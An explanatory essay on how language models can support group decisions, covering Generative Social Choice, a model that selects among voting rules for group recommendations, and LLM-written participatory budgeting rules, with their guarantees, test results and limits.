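The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, instead look for a short list of statements that represents the different views in a population. Suppose the list should have five statements for 100 people, so that each represents 20. Their process works like this:

1. A model writes a statement that some 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. Formally, it maximizes the 20th-highest rating.
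2. A model predicts everyone's rating of that statement. The program assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and sets them aside.
3. The program repeats both steps with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues prove that this process guarantees what they call balanced justified representation. If 20 or more people would all rate some possible statement at 5 or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate at 5 or higher. The same holds for any other rating.

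The proof starts from the first round in which the program assigns a statement to anyone in that group. The whole group is still available at the start of that round, so there is a statement that at least 20 people rate at 5 or higher. The model's statement must do at least as well, so the 20 people who receive it all rate it at 5 or higher, and at least one of them belongs to the group.

The guarantee assumes that the model always finds the best possible statement and predicts ratings perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o came to this, using a survey of 100 US residents about abortion policy. On a scale from 0 to 6, its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time.

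GPT-4o could write a good statement for a given set of people, but it was poor at the first step, identifying which people could agree. Fish and colleagues therefore had it rate each person's views on 50 features and used a standard clustering program to form the groups, so code did part of the judging as well as the counting.

They then asked another 100 people about the five resulting statements. Eighty-four felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". This is good evidence that the list was useful, but it doesn't confirm the guarantee, because there could be an unwritten statement that 20 people would have liked better.

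The amount of text a model can handle also limits the guarantee. With 100 people and five statements, no process can guarantee this kind of representation if each request for a statement covers at most 16 people. But the proof uses contrived preferences. If people's views have enough structure, the process can succeed with high probability using random samples whose size doesn't have to grow with the population.

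A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total word count. Each group's share of the text should roughly match its share of the population.

These processes prevent a summary from ignoring a large group of people who agree with one another, as long as the model's predictions are accurate. If its predictions for that group are wrong, the program may assign the members a statement they dislike and still count them as represented.

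### Letting a model select the rule

The model has a smaller role in the group recommender by Waterschoot and colleagues, where code applies six voting rules and a trained model chooses among the results. Each candidate recommendation is therefore the correct result of a known rule. The model, a fine-tuned version of the open model OLMo, scores each candidate five times to imitate five human judges. This requires 30 model runs per group, which can take several minutes on some hardware.

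OLMo's training data began with 890 human judgments, which consisted of scores without reasons. The team had DeepSeek-V3.1 write several justifications for each judgment, expanding the set to 5,318 examples.

People rated the selected recommendations 0.81 on average for consensus (whether the members would agree) on the scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.76 for always using ADD. Across all groups, the article reports a significant lead in consensus only over MPL. The abstract also says the selected recommendations scored highest for satisfaction, but the article's results contradict this.

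The team chose the fine-tuned OLMo because the spread of its scores came closest to the spread of human scores. That comparison is a weak test of judgment, because randomly shuffling the human scores among the groups would match the spread perfectly without showing which groups had fair recommendations. The later study with 284 people is much better evidence because it tested the recommendations themselves.

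The design prevents arithmetic mistakes and the selection of options that none of the six rules would choose. The model can still misjudge how people will react and select the wrong rule. The group also doesn't learn which rule applies until it has submitted its ratings, so who has the authority to choose the rule remains an open question.

### Voting rules written by a model

A model can also write the program that will count the ballots, before anyone votes. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) applies this approach to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend a fixed amount of public money. In the paper's system, LLMRule, GPT-4o mini writes Python functions that give each project a priority score. A program then funds projects in order of priority, skipping any that no longer fit the budget.

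LLMRule tests each function on past elections, keeps the best ones, and has the model modify or combine them. A function's grade is the total voter satisfaction it achieves as a share of the maximum, minus a penalty of 1 if its fairness score falls below a threshold. For each group of voters who approve the same projects and whose share of the budget would pay for them, the fairness score compares what the worst-served member gets with what those projects would have provided.

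One of the resulting functions, for ballots on which voters mark the projects they approve, is

priority = √(share of voters who approve) / (1 + cost / budget).

Suppose 49 percent of voters approve a project that costs 40 percent of the budget, and 36 percent approve one that costs 10 percent. The projects' priorities are 0.7 / 1.4 = 0.50 and 0.6 / 1.1 = 0.55, so the cheaper project comes first.

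GPT-4o mini described this function as a geometric mean of approval and cost, which doesn't quite match the rule. An ordinary geometric mean would take the square root of the whole expression, and the more popular project would then come first, by 0.59 to 0.57. But anyone who reads the code can see what the rule does, and that a project can't lose its funding by gaining approvals if the other projects' approvals stay the same.

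Thach and colleagues used 617 real elections from Europe and North America. They developed the rules on elections with fewer than 1,000 voters and tested them partly on larger ones. The table gives the results for 225 larger elections with approval ballots. A voter's satisfaction is the total cost of the funded projects they approve.

| Rule | Share of maximum satisfaction | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
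| Maximize total satisfaction | 100% | 0.54 |
| Fund the most approved projects first | 97% | 0.69 |
| LLMRule | 81% | 0.90 |
| Method of Equal Shares, with leftover money spent | 80% | 0.93 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 70% | 0.96 |

The last two are existing rules designed to give groups of voters a proportional say. LLMRule achieved slightly more satisfaction than the Method of Equal Shares and slightly less fairness, which is a reasonable trade-off but not a clear improvement. When satisfaction meant the number of approved projects that received funding, a simple existing greedy rule satisfied voters about as well as LLMRule (98.4 percent against 98.6) and was fairer (0.967 against 0.941).

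Once a city adopts a function like this, it counts votes without a language model, and the same ballots always give the same result. The city can also test the function on past elections before adopting it. But good results on past elections don't prove that a rule will treat every group fairly in a new one, whereas researchers have proved some fairness guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares. LLMRule also depends on what its designers chose to measure. If cost is a poor measure of how much residents value a project, the search will optimize rules for the wrong goal.

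### Should the model decide instead?

Instead of using these systems, a group could give a model everyone's messages and ask it to decide. The best argument for this is that people can explain themselves in ordinary language. Someone who ranks a seafood restaurant last may be allergic to shellfish or may just prefer pizza. The ranking is the same in both cases, but a model given the messages can rule the restaurant out because of an allergy and only weigh a preference. The Habermas Machine's reward model also takes people's reasons as input, but the count uses only the resulting rankings, so it can't distinguish an objection from a mild preference.

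A model can also suggest options that nobody listed. Fish and colleagues give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could not choose anything between staying in the European Union and leaving it. In one Habermas Machine session on compulsory voting, the winning statement proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which, according to *habermas machine*, no participant had suggested. The machine produced this compromise with a fixed program counting the votes, so a group can get new proposals without giving up exact counting.

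Separating the prediction of rankings from the count also makes mistakes easier to find. If a participant objects to the result, the group can compare that person's predicted ranking with their real one, correct it and run the count again. Tessler and colleagues propose showing people these predictions during the process for that reason. When a model gives a verdict directly, the group has no predicted rankings to correct. A model that runs code can also count accurately, and if it shows the ballots it used, the group can check them in the same way.

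Counting votes with a fixed program does not make the whole process neutral, because someone still has to decide whether the system should seek agreement at all and which voting rule it should use. If the rule is badly chosen, a correct program will still apply it. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the values built into the Habermas Machine's design and what they imply for democracy.

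A small group could sensibly let a model suggest extra options and turn each person's message into a ranking, then have everyone correct their own ranking before a program counts the votes. The group would also remove options that someone can't accept, such as the seafood restaurant, before the count. This takes another round of messages, which may be too much trouble for choosing dinner but is a small burden when dividing a budget.
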